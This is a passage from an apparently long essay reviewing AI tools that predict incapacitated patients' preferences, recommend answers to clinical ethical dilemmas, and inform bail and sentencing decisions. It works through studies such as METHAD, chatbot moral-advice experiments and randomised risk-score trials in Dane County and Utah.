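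In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues draw hope from a study in which language models imitated 1,052 people after reading long interviews with them, and scored about 85%. The score is the share of people's survey answers that the models matched, divided by the share that people themselves repeated two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that something like 85% accuracy would be far better than most surrogates. If people repeated 80% of their answers, though, a score of 85% would mean that the models matched 68% of all answers, the same as the surrogates in the 2006 review.

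### Reasons, changing minds and family pressure

Critics of the 2014 design object that a patient's age or religion is not her reason for wanting anything. Two women of the same age and faith can disagree about ventilators, and a surrogate who relies on statistics about women like them ignores what each one thinks. The burglar could object to his risk score on similar grounds, though here the aim is to give the patient what she would want. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment even if nobody knows why, and that surrogates often don't know the reasons either. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% supported using such software for them if they lost capacity and 15.2% opposed it. For those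 in favour, relying on a prediction is arguably part of respecting their wishes. The objection remains strong for the 15.2%, and for anyone whose views are unusual for their group.

Preferences also change. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable over time. A predictor that perfectly captured patients' earlier preferences would therefore match their later ones only about 70% of the time. Directives and surrogates' memories go out of date too, and Earp and colleagues point out that software could include material from the patient's last few weeks. But this helps only if the model gives the recent material enough weight, and a few weeks of messages are a tiny part of a lifetime's writing.

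Another worry is that families will feel they have to follow the software's prediction, or that a relative who disagrees will have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that using the software should normally be optional, that families should get counselling about how it works, and that hospital policies should keep relatives and doctors responsible for the decision. They add that disagreeing with the prediction might prompt relatives to ask whether they are acting on the patient's wishes or their own.

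Nobody can yet measure how often families would defer to predictors in real hospitals, but the nearest evidence suggests that they often would not. I.M. Matters' *Decision aid did not help surrogates, clinicians agree on treatment goals* (2019) reports a randomised trial in 13 intensive care units. A web-based aid suggested a treatment goal based on what surrogates had said about the patient's values, and nearly all the surrogates chose a more aggressive goal. This is only partly reassuring, because although they may have been right about the patient, they may instead have found it too hard to let go. Of the 26 experienced surrogates whom Howard and colleagues interviewed, 21 supported predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use them.

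### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026) makes a more basic objection to models tuned on a patient's writing in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the writing contains evidence of what the patient would want, the family should read that evidence directly, with its date and context, because training a model on it loses both. If the writing contains no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer, based on patterns in its general training data. That answer is no more personal than a prediction from a population survey, but it looks more personal.

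Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. If Alice messaged a friend a month ago that she could think of nothing worse than paralysis, that message is better evidence than a model's paraphrase of it. If Alice never wrote about anything relevant, the model's prediction is a guess. Marchegiani thinks the most realistic case is one where the evidence is mixed. In that case, Alice repeated for years her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin. Lately she has told a friend that she doubts it, but she still repeats it to her family because she fears their judgment. A model trained on all this will probably reproduce the view she expressed most often.

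Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would quote relevant statements word for word, with dates and links to the originals, and sort them into those for and against treatment. She concedes that this is worse for privacy, since relatives could learn of an affair or a secret loss of faith.

Earp and colleagues replied to their critics a month before Marchegiani's paper came out, so they don't answer her directly, but parts of their reply bear on her argument. They suggest that a model's prediction could come with a reason, such as an email from 1990 in which a man wrote that he would never want to live in his friend's father's condition. This mostly supports Marchegiani's argument, because the family would want to see the email, if only to check that it was real, and a search tool would show it to them.

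They argue more convincingly that predictions should be compared with what happens now. An imperfect prediction may be better than none for patients who have no relatives or friends to speak for them. Marchegiani could answer that a survey-based predictor would also help these patients and that the basis of its predictions would be clearer.

The dilemma also leaves out a middle case, in which a patient has left a hundred small clues about how she handled pain, independence and risk, none of which settles anything alone. A list of a hundred quotations might not help her family, but a model could in principle combine them. The kidney study gives some reason to doubt that today's models do this well. Predictors that question people in advance seem most likely to avoid the dilemma, because the answers are clearly relevant and the software is needed only to extend them to a situation the person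 wasn't asked about. Earp and colleagues also mention a proposal to show people the predictions while they can still correct and approve them. An approved prediction would be an advance directive, so it would also meet Buchanan and Brock's point. Neither kind of tool would find what the woman in the coma said to her sister, unless one of the two women had written it down.

### When the daughter disagrees

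Suppose a 74-year-old man is on a ventilator after a severe stroke. He left no advance directive, and his daughter is his surrogate. A survey-based predictor gives an 80% chance that he would refuse further treatment, but his daughter says he would want to continue it.

If the 80% estimate is well calibrated, about one in five men like him would want to continue, so she may well be right. How far her opinion should shift the estimate depends on how reliable she is. Suppose she would be right 70% of the time whichever he wanted, which is close to the average for surrogates. Her statement is then about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as likely if he would want to continue as if he would refuse. The odds of refusal fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, which lowers the probability from 80% to about 63%.

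She may have better evidence than a general impression. Suppose he faced the same choice after an earlier stroke and insisted on the ventilator. A man who would want it now might be ten times as likely to have done that as a man who would refuse it, and the probability of refusal would then fall to 29%. So the doctor should ask her what he said or did that makes her think he would want it, rather than simply weigh her opinion against the software's prediction.

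Whether she should agree to stop treatment depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the 63% chance that he would refuse it. By the same reasoning as for the court's threshold, if stopping treatment he wanted would be L times as bad as continuing treatment he didn't want, she should agree to stop only when the probability of refusal is above L/(1 + L). At 63%, that means stopping only if L is below about 1.7. Under substituted judgment, L should reflect how he would compare the two mistakes. A man who feared being kept alive against his will more than he feared dying early would put L below 1.

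If she follows the prediction, she is responsible for deciding to trust it. She should have asked what it was based on and told the doctors what she knew. If she didn't mention the earlier stroke because the prediction seemed conclusive, she withheld evidence that perhaps nobody else had. She isn't to blame for an error in the survey or the model that she couldn't have found. The developers and the hospital that chose the software are responsible for that.

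If she follows her own view, she is responsible for having asked what he would want. When she says "He'd fight on," she may also mean that she can't bear to lose him, and Prince and colleagues list guilt among the reasons families prolong treatment. She should give the doctors honest reasons that are about him, but she doesn't have to prove the software wrong, and going against an 80% prediction is not in itself a fault.

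The patient will probably never be able to tell the person deciding for him whether she chose correctly, so others can judge her only by how she decided. If the hospital's rules let the prediction stand unless she gives a compelling reason, and she gives in because she can't put her reason into words, the hospital shares responsibility for the result.

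## Systems that recommend an answer to an ethical question

A preference predictor estimates what a patient would want, and someone else still has to decide whether to act on that estimate. A few systems go further and recommend what to do. For the woman in the coma, such a system might recommend stopping the ventilator, rather than only giving a fact that bears on the choice, such as that about one in ten patients like her wake up.

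Later events can't settle a question of value, so developers test moral advice against the opinions of ethicists or doctors. A good score means the software agrees with those people, who may be wrong.

A court's release matrix also recommends an action, but local officials wrote its values into each cell, where anyone can read them. Most of the systems below instead get their values from examples.

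### MedEthEx, the forerunner

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program for a single dilemma. The dilemma arises when a competent adult has refused a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program uses three of the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the most influential framework in the field. Beneficence means doing the patient good, non-maleficence means not causing harm, and respect for autonomy means letting patients decide about their own bodies. The program leaves out the fourth principle, justice. The user rates how far each option satisfies or violates each of the three principles, from −2 to +2.

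In one training case, a man's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for non-maleficence, +2 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy, a total of +3. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2, a total of −2. The ethicists chose to accept his refusal, so adding up the scores would give the wrong result.

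The program used four such cases to derive a rule that covers all 18 possible combinations of ratings. Under this rule, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

An advantage of this rule is that anyone can read it and argue with it. But the hard part is often judging whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and the user still has to do that. In another training case, a man with a large growth on his face refuses safe surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor thinks he is depressed, so under the rule the doctor should try again to persuade him. If the doctor had seen his resignation as a settled choice, the recommendation under the same rule would have been to accept his refusal.

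*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 44 papers on systems that recommend answers to ethical questions. Only one of the papers reported empirical research. According to the review, one such system, MedEthEx, never got past testing.

### How METHAD reaches a recommendation

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a single program intended to cover many kinds of dilemma. The user enters 20 facts and ratings about a case, and METHAD then advises for or against a medical intervention.

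Some of METHAD's questions concern the patient's present health. The beneficence questions cover how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely that is, and whether the patient cares more about length or quality. The non-maleficence questions cover the same points for possible harm, as well as how much risk the patient is willing to take. The autonomy questions cover the patient's age and capacity to decide, how well any advance directive fits the situation, and how much the surrogate knows about the patient's wishes. If nobody knows those wishes, the recommendation should depend only on benefits and harms.

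METHAD's team left out justice because there is no agreed theory of how to distribute medical resources fairly. Its recommendations therefore can't account for whether another patient needs the same intensive-care bed.

A fuzzy cognitive map turns the answers into a recommendation. It is a network in which each node stands for a recognisable concept, such as capacity or beneficence, and holds a number. The links have positive or negative weights. At each step, the software updates each node by adding up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by the weight of its link, and converting the total into a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. It repeats this until the numbers settle. The final value of the output node runs from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly for it).

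METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 links, but an invented map with three nodes is enough to show the arithmetic. Two of them, "benefit" and "refusal", are inputs that stay fixed at 0 or 1. The third, "recommendation", starts at 0.5 and also depends on its own previous value, so it changes gradually:

x = 2 × benefit − 4 × refusal + previous recommendation

new recommendation = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose a competent patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, so benefit and refusal are both 1. At the first step, x = 2 − 4 + 0.5 = −1.5, which gives a recommendation of 0.18. At the second step, x = 2 − 4 + 0.18 = −1.82, which gives 0.14. The table shows the later steps and two variations.

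| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| She does not refuse | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| She refuses, but refusal has a weight of −1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

In the last row, the map recommends giving her blood against her will, only because one weight is too small.

Meier and colleagues set METHAD's weights with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps the sets that produce answers closest to the agreed ones for 69 training cases, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats the process. The cases came from medical ethics casebooks. Where a book gave no preferred answer, the team's ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide.

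METHAD's output is a forecast of what a committee would advise, which makes it closer to advice about facts than it looks. A doctor who sees a score of 0.8 can reasonably conclude that a committee would probably favour the treatment, though 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance. To conclude that the treatment is right, the doctor must also assume that committees usually get such cases right.

### How well METHAD did

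An early version of METHAD had much the same fault as the one in the last row of the table. For competent patients who refused highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood, its output in favour of treating them was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the agreed answer. In most training cases, the patient wanted the treatment that would help most. The algorithm therefore had few examples in which a refusal outweighed a large benefit, so the team added more. The team could fix the fault because the ethicists already knew what the answer should be and noticed that METHAD's output was wrong. They could easily have missed a similar fault in a less familiar kind of case.

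For the main test, Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits. Its answers matched the ethicists' in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
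| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

The mental health figure means little, because each test set contained only one such case. The 60% for futile treatment is more informative, since doctors and families often disagree about futility and might well want advice. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) quotes the bioethicist Craig Klugman, who asks about the 25% of cases in which METHAD and the ethicists disagreed. Ethicists may also disagree with each other about some of these cases, but a doctor can't tell whether her patient's case is one of them.

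Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the inputs are subjective, so different users would get different results. In the case of the woman in the coma, one doctor might enter that her sister is well informed about her wishes, because of the remark about the nursing home, while another might enter that the sister knows little, because the remark was casual. Each would get a precise number that doesn't show they disagreed about how much the sister knows.

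They also argue that METHAD leans towards intervention because it has no neutral midpoint, and any score of 0.5 or more counts as approval. This is partly a complaint about how the team scored the tests, since a user who sees 0.52 can still treat it as a close call. But the worry is reasonable, because the invented map settles at 0.66, in favour of treatment, when the treatment does nothing and the patient hasn't refused it. Training should remove this crude fault, but users ought to know what number a system gives when there is no reason either way.

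METHAD's developers did not intend it to replace human decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* (2022), they concluded that machine intelligence was not yet sophisticated enough to risk letting it judge real patients. They also suggested using METHAD to give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee, which is somewhat at odds with their caution because those cases involve real patients too. In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) still thought decisions about real patients were "best left to humans for the time being" and recommended these tools for teaching.

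### Asking a chatbot

Doctors can get moral advice without special software. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The figure covers every kind of use, and it is unclear how much involves ethics.

Ethicists quoted by Kusterbeck worry that clinicians will ask a chatbot instead of requesting an ethics consultation. Klugman points out that an algorithm is easier to ignore than a colleague who has written a note in the patient's chart. Benjamin Krohmal, who directs a hospital ethics centre in Washington, says talking to patients, relatives and staff often resolves a disagreement or uncovers a fact that changes the question. An ethicist who calls the woman's sister may learn about her remark, but a chatbot can use only what the doctor types in.

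Early chatbots also made ethical mistakes. Meier discusses a 2023 test in which GPT-4 was given the case of a woman in labour who refused a caesarean that her doctor thought necessary. Its answer covered all four principles but equated overriding her refusal for her own sake with overriding it to protect the baby, and the difference between them makes the case difficult. It also recommended neither performing the caesarean nor respecting her refusal. Companies often restrict their chatbots from giving definite ethical advice, so a doctor who needs an answer may get only a list of considerations.

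Newer models do very well on questions that professional rules answer. In BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2 scored 22 out of 22 on a test about professional boundaries, and DeepSeek scored 21. True dilemmas are harder to score. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) found that most models gave technically correct information about clinical dilemmas but did not point out the conflict between principles, as an ethics consultant would.

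Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to answer yes or no to 60 dilemmas. Pairs of models gave the same answer 79% of the time on average (kappa 0.55), so switching models would reverse the advice in about one case in five. Some of the disagreement came from a small, older Llama model that answered yes much less often than the others. The models' median stated confidence ranged from 0.75 for Claude to 0.95 for Gemini.

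The researchers deliberately set no correct answers, so their study can't show which model gave better advice. A typical scenario was also only 18 words long. Real cases have much more detail, which might make the models' advice more similar or more different.

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing models with an ethics committee. Five physicians answered 44 invented questions about patient autonomy, and the researchers compared the majority answer to each question with the answers of three models. GPT-4o matched the majority on 27 questions, Llama 3.1 on 26 and Gemini 1.5 on 22. The physicians worked in emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, so a committee of trained ethicists might have answered differently.

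After the researchers improved the prompts, the models matched the physicians on 38 to 40 of the 44 questions. This is weak evidence of how they would do on new cases, because the researchers kept reworking the prompts on the same questions until they could get no more matches. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. Gemini's first answer was that the surgeon could go ahead. Its answer changed when the researchers reworded the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", but a doctor would need to have already noticed the consent problem to word the question that way.

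The three models' answers also agreed with each other (kappa 0.73) almost as closely as the physicians' answers did (kappa 0.77), but they often differed from the physicians' answers. Getting the same answer from a second chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

Models can also make mistakes on cases that resemble familiar ones. MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) describes a study led by Mount Sinai in New York, in which researchers altered well-known ethics scenarios and models often still gave the usual answer. In the usual version of one scenario, parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child. The researchers changed it so that the parents had agreed, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal.

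The wording of a question can change the advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models tested leaned towards answering "no". A doctor could therefore get opposite advice depending on whether they ask "Should we continue treatment?" or "Should we stop?" A model's answer may also obscure how close a choice is. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that models rarely chose to toss a coin between two patients, whereas people were more willing to admit that they couldn't decide. Companies have since replaced the models used in all these studies, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but asking the same question in both directions is still a quick way to check for this bias.

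### Whether moral advice changes people's minds

Lok Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked people which patients should receive a donor kidney and gave them random feedback, supposedly from an AI, on their decisions. The researchers found some evidence that this feedback influenced later judgments, and that it had different effects when it supposedly came from human experts.

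In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed one of these arguments to each of 767 Americans, who then judged a dilemma of this kind. People tended to agree with whichever argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without the argument.

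*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a later experiment by the same researchers, again found that advice influenced people's moral judgments. It also found that people followed advice as readily without reasons as with them, whether it came from ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, explaining a recommendation won't necessarily make people think harder about it.

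People seem to trust artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) found this in four studies with 2,604 participants, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser more often in future than with a human one.

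The quality of the advice can have the opposite effect. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist", written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that made the same kind of comparison with people who had experience of ethical decisions. The researchers first gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that differences in style would not decide the result.

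These findings are compatible, because people can distrust a kind of adviser in general, yet like a particular piece of its advice and be influenced without noticing. A hospital therefore can't rely on doctors' stated scepticism to protect them from bad moral advice. But the participants in the experiments by Krügel and colleagues had no patient, no colleagues to consult and nothing at stake. The effect on a doctor who has known a family for a week could be much smaller.

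### Acting on moral advice without understanding it

Suppose a system advises the woman's doctor to stop treatment. The doctor has good reason to think the system is usually right, but can't see why it would be right here. Philosophers call acting on such advice moral deference, and they disagree about whether it is acceptable.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell (2014) imagined an app that answers moral questions. Hardly anyone minds relying on an app for directions, but something seems wrong with a person who looks up whether to keep a promise. Howell explains the difference by arguing that good character includes seeing and caring about the reasons for an action, and someone who only follows the app may do neither.

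Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, argues that people should aim for moral understanding as well as correct moral beliefs. Someone with moral understanding can explain why an action is right and apply the same reasons to a new case. If a patient's sister asks why treatment is stopping, she should not have to accept "the software recommended it" as an answer. A doctor who doesn't understand the reasons for the recommendation also won't know whether it still applies when the next patient differs in one important respect. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* raises a similar concern about staff who can't justify a decision based on an opaque recommendation.

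David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) gives the best argument for deferring to moral advice. A wrong moral decision usually harms someone else. Suppose the doctor would decide wrongly in 30 of 100 such cases and the adviser in 15. Insisting on personal judgment looks self-indulgent if 15 more patients suffer a wrong decision so that the doctor can understand the reasons. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) adds that people often seek moral advice for good reasons, such as knowing that their own interests are distorting their judgment. A doctor who has argued with a family all night might be wise to seek advice too.

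Enoch's argument seems right if the doctor knows that the adviser is more reliable, but this is very hard to establish. Checking a moral adviser's record, unlike a weather forecaster's, requires someone who already knows the right answers. METHAD's 75% agreement with ethicists would support deferring to it only if the doctor agreed with them less often and the ethicists were usually right. So the evidence for today's systems does not justify deferring to them on a decision as grave as withdrawing life support.

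The doctor can still use the advice without deferring to it. Hills accepts that people may take moral advice as something to think about. If a chatbot argues that the woman's remark was about permanent dependence and not a few weeks on a ventilator, the doctor can compare this with what the sister remembers. Meier warns that the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. This matters less when the doctor can assess the argument independently, because whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on its source. But there is a serious worry that the doctor won't assess it, given the finding that people follow verdicts without reasons as readily as verdicts with them.

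### Advisers that only ask questions

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) discusses two designs that try to leave more of the moral thinking to the user. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed one of them, an adviser that would apply the user's own principles within basic limits, such as never advising anyone to kill.

Liu and colleagues object that people do not have one fixed set of principles to enter. Their priorities change with experience and with the situation, and this flexibility is often useful. A doctor who ranked autonomy first when setting up the adviser might reasonably give it less weight when a terrified patient refuses a simple operation. The basic limits also need interpretation. A ban on advising anyone to kill doesn't settle whether to switch off a ventilator, because people disagree about whether that counts as killing.

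Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers think that the user of such an adviser would be too passive, deciding only whether to obey. People might lose the skill of moral judgment through lack of practice, a worry that Benzinger and colleagues also found in the literature on clinical ethics. Lara and Deckers instead propose a Socratic assistant, which would help users examine their own reasoning through dialogue and leave the verdict to them.

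For the woman in the coma, it might ask her doctor:

- What exactly did she say to her sister, and what had she just seen?
- Would you give the same advice if the intensive care unit were half empty?
- What test result next week would change your mind?

The second question might reveal that demand for beds influenced a decision the doctor believed was only about the patient. A METHAD score of 0.3 would not have revealed this.

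An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. One that asked a great deal about suffering and nothing about recovery would push doctors towards stopping treatment, much as a slanted summary would. Doctors might find this harder to notice than a bad recommendation, because the conclusion would feel like their own.

A Socratic assistant also takes time, which makes it little use when nobody is sure whether a patient who is bleeding heavily has refused blood. The woman's doctors have several days, so they can answer its questions before they decide.

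## What judges and clinicians do with the advice

Even excellent advice helps a defendant or patient only if it changes what the judge or doctor decides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore separate three questions about court tools: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than the judge, and whether the judge decides better with it. A tool can predict fairly well and still do worse than an experienced judge. It can also predict better than the judge without improving decisions, if the judge ignores it or overrides it in the wrong cases.

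In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to GPT-4 barely helped doctors. Fifty American doctors worked through written cases, and the median score was 76% for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those who had only their usual reference sources. Yet GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

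### Errors that nobody sees

To check whether advice improves a judge's decisions, researchers would need to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see. Assuming that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score can mislead, because the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that is missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

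Random assignment avoids part of the problem. In a hypothetical example, a court shows the judge a risk score in a random half of its hearings, and the defendants don't know whether the judge has seen their score.

| Per 1,000 hearings | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, no new arrest | 600 | 580 |
| Released without cash bail, new arrest | 150 | 145 |
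| Cash bail | 250 | 275 |

Because the split was random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. Nobody knows that number, but the judge released 20 fewer of these people when given the score, so 20 more must have received cash bail needlessly. Missed offences fell by five, which means the score caused a net 15 extra errors per 1,000 hearings. Researchers can calculate this without knowing how any particular person in jail would have behaved.

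### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of this kind with researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing, a court commissioner acting as judge chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying, and cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free. In a random half of cases, the judge received the PSA's scores and the county matrix's recommendation based on them.

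*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and the recommendation was usually harsher. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is a better measure of the tool's influence than the overall agreement rate of roughly 70%.

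The judge's decisions did not become more accurate. Neither missed offences nor needless cash bail changed significantly, whether overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. There was also no sign that the judge overrode the right recommendations.

The score never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done by itself. The range was informative because the score was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed. In those cases the judge had released the person, so the researchers could see what happened next. Following the score automatically would have led to substantially more needless cash bail, with no clear reduction in missed offences.

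Whether that makes the judge better depends on L in the threshold formula, which here is the harm of a needless cash bail relative to that of a missed offence. The judge's unaided decisions were clearly preferable to the score when L was between 1.78 and 100. At lower values, down to 0.01, the data did not show which was better. Someone who thinks a missed burglary is much worse than a needless bail demand could still favour the score, but the trial provides no evidence for that choice.

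The researchers also gave the nine facts behind the PSA to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless cash bail. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of what a newer model would do, especially one given the full case file.

The complete trial told much the same story. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the scores moved decisions modestly in the recommended direction. The change is easiest to see among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest:

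| Decision for people scoring 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail up to $500 | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

Yet 28% of people whose judge had the PSA were arrested again before their case ended, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

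Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations but stress that neither is certain. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. The other is that bail hardly changed anyone's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss court under a lighter decision but not under a stricter one.

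The second explanation would limit what even a perfect forecast could do. The PSA led judges to move 13 of every 100 people with a score of 5 from a signature bond to cash bail. If bail could deter 5% of those 13, the change would prevent less than one arrest per 100 people. A better score would help such a court less than a measure that works better than bail, such as the court-date reminders that the PSA's guidance favours.

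### The same tool in Utah

The PSA was harsher than the judge in Wisconsin but more lenient than the judges in Utah. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a second randomised trial, in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision from a paper file, usually with a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer.

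Judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it. Including the few cases in which the judge was more lenient than the recommendation, decisions differed from it in about 58% of cases without the PSA and 52% with it. Agreement was far lower than in Dane County, but seeing the recommendation raised it by about the same amount, six percentage points.

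Whether this was an improvement again depends on values. The PSA pushed Utah's judges towards release, so Imai and colleagues find that decisions made with it look better the more one counts cash bail as a harm in itself. They had to assume more than the Dane County researchers did, because most disagreements involved people who had not been released, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if they had been. Their assumption is more believable than usual because they obtained the same papers that the judges read.

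They also share Upturn's objection that a risk score doesn't show how much risk would remain under conditions such as bail or supervision. For some people, bail might even increase the risk, perhaps by causing them to lose a job. Ideally, a court would estimate each person's risk under every available option, but the researchers have not built a tool that does this.

### Larger gains on paper

The most optimistic evidence comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that following the model could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

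The gains were possible because the judges were inconsistent about high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They were also too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones. A second model, which only imitated the judges' usual decisions, did better than the judges, apparently because it left out their day-to-day variation.

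Kleinberg and colleagues handled the selective labels problem by using the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released many more people than others, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to see how people behaved when a stricter judge would have jailed them. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

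This is consistent with the Dane County results. The New York model could find complicated patterns that the PSA's few whole-number points cannot express, and the simulation assumed that courts would follow the model. A later analysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan supports a more limited use of algorithms. It found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct, and that replacing their decisions where they made those errors would help. Replacing every decision gave ambiguous results.

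Studies comparing courts before and after they adopted a risk tool also show better results than the trials. A meta-analysis of 22 such studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found less incarceration and slightly less reoffending with risk tools. It rated the evidence as weak because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. Counties that adopt a risk tool have often decided to jail fewer people anyway, so the tool may not be what reduced incarceration.

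### What judges are trying to do

Judges in Virginia are free to depart from the state's sentencing tool, which identifies low-risk people convicted of drug, fraud and larceny offences who could receive an alternative to prison, such as probation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the tool, but with no detectable sign of the predicted gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

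If judges had strictly followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter overall and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Young people would have received longer sentences, because youth raises the score. Judges often departed from the tool to spare them, and a judge who thinks the young are less to blame for their crimes has a good reason to do so even if the prediction is right. The same discretion allowed judges to give Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

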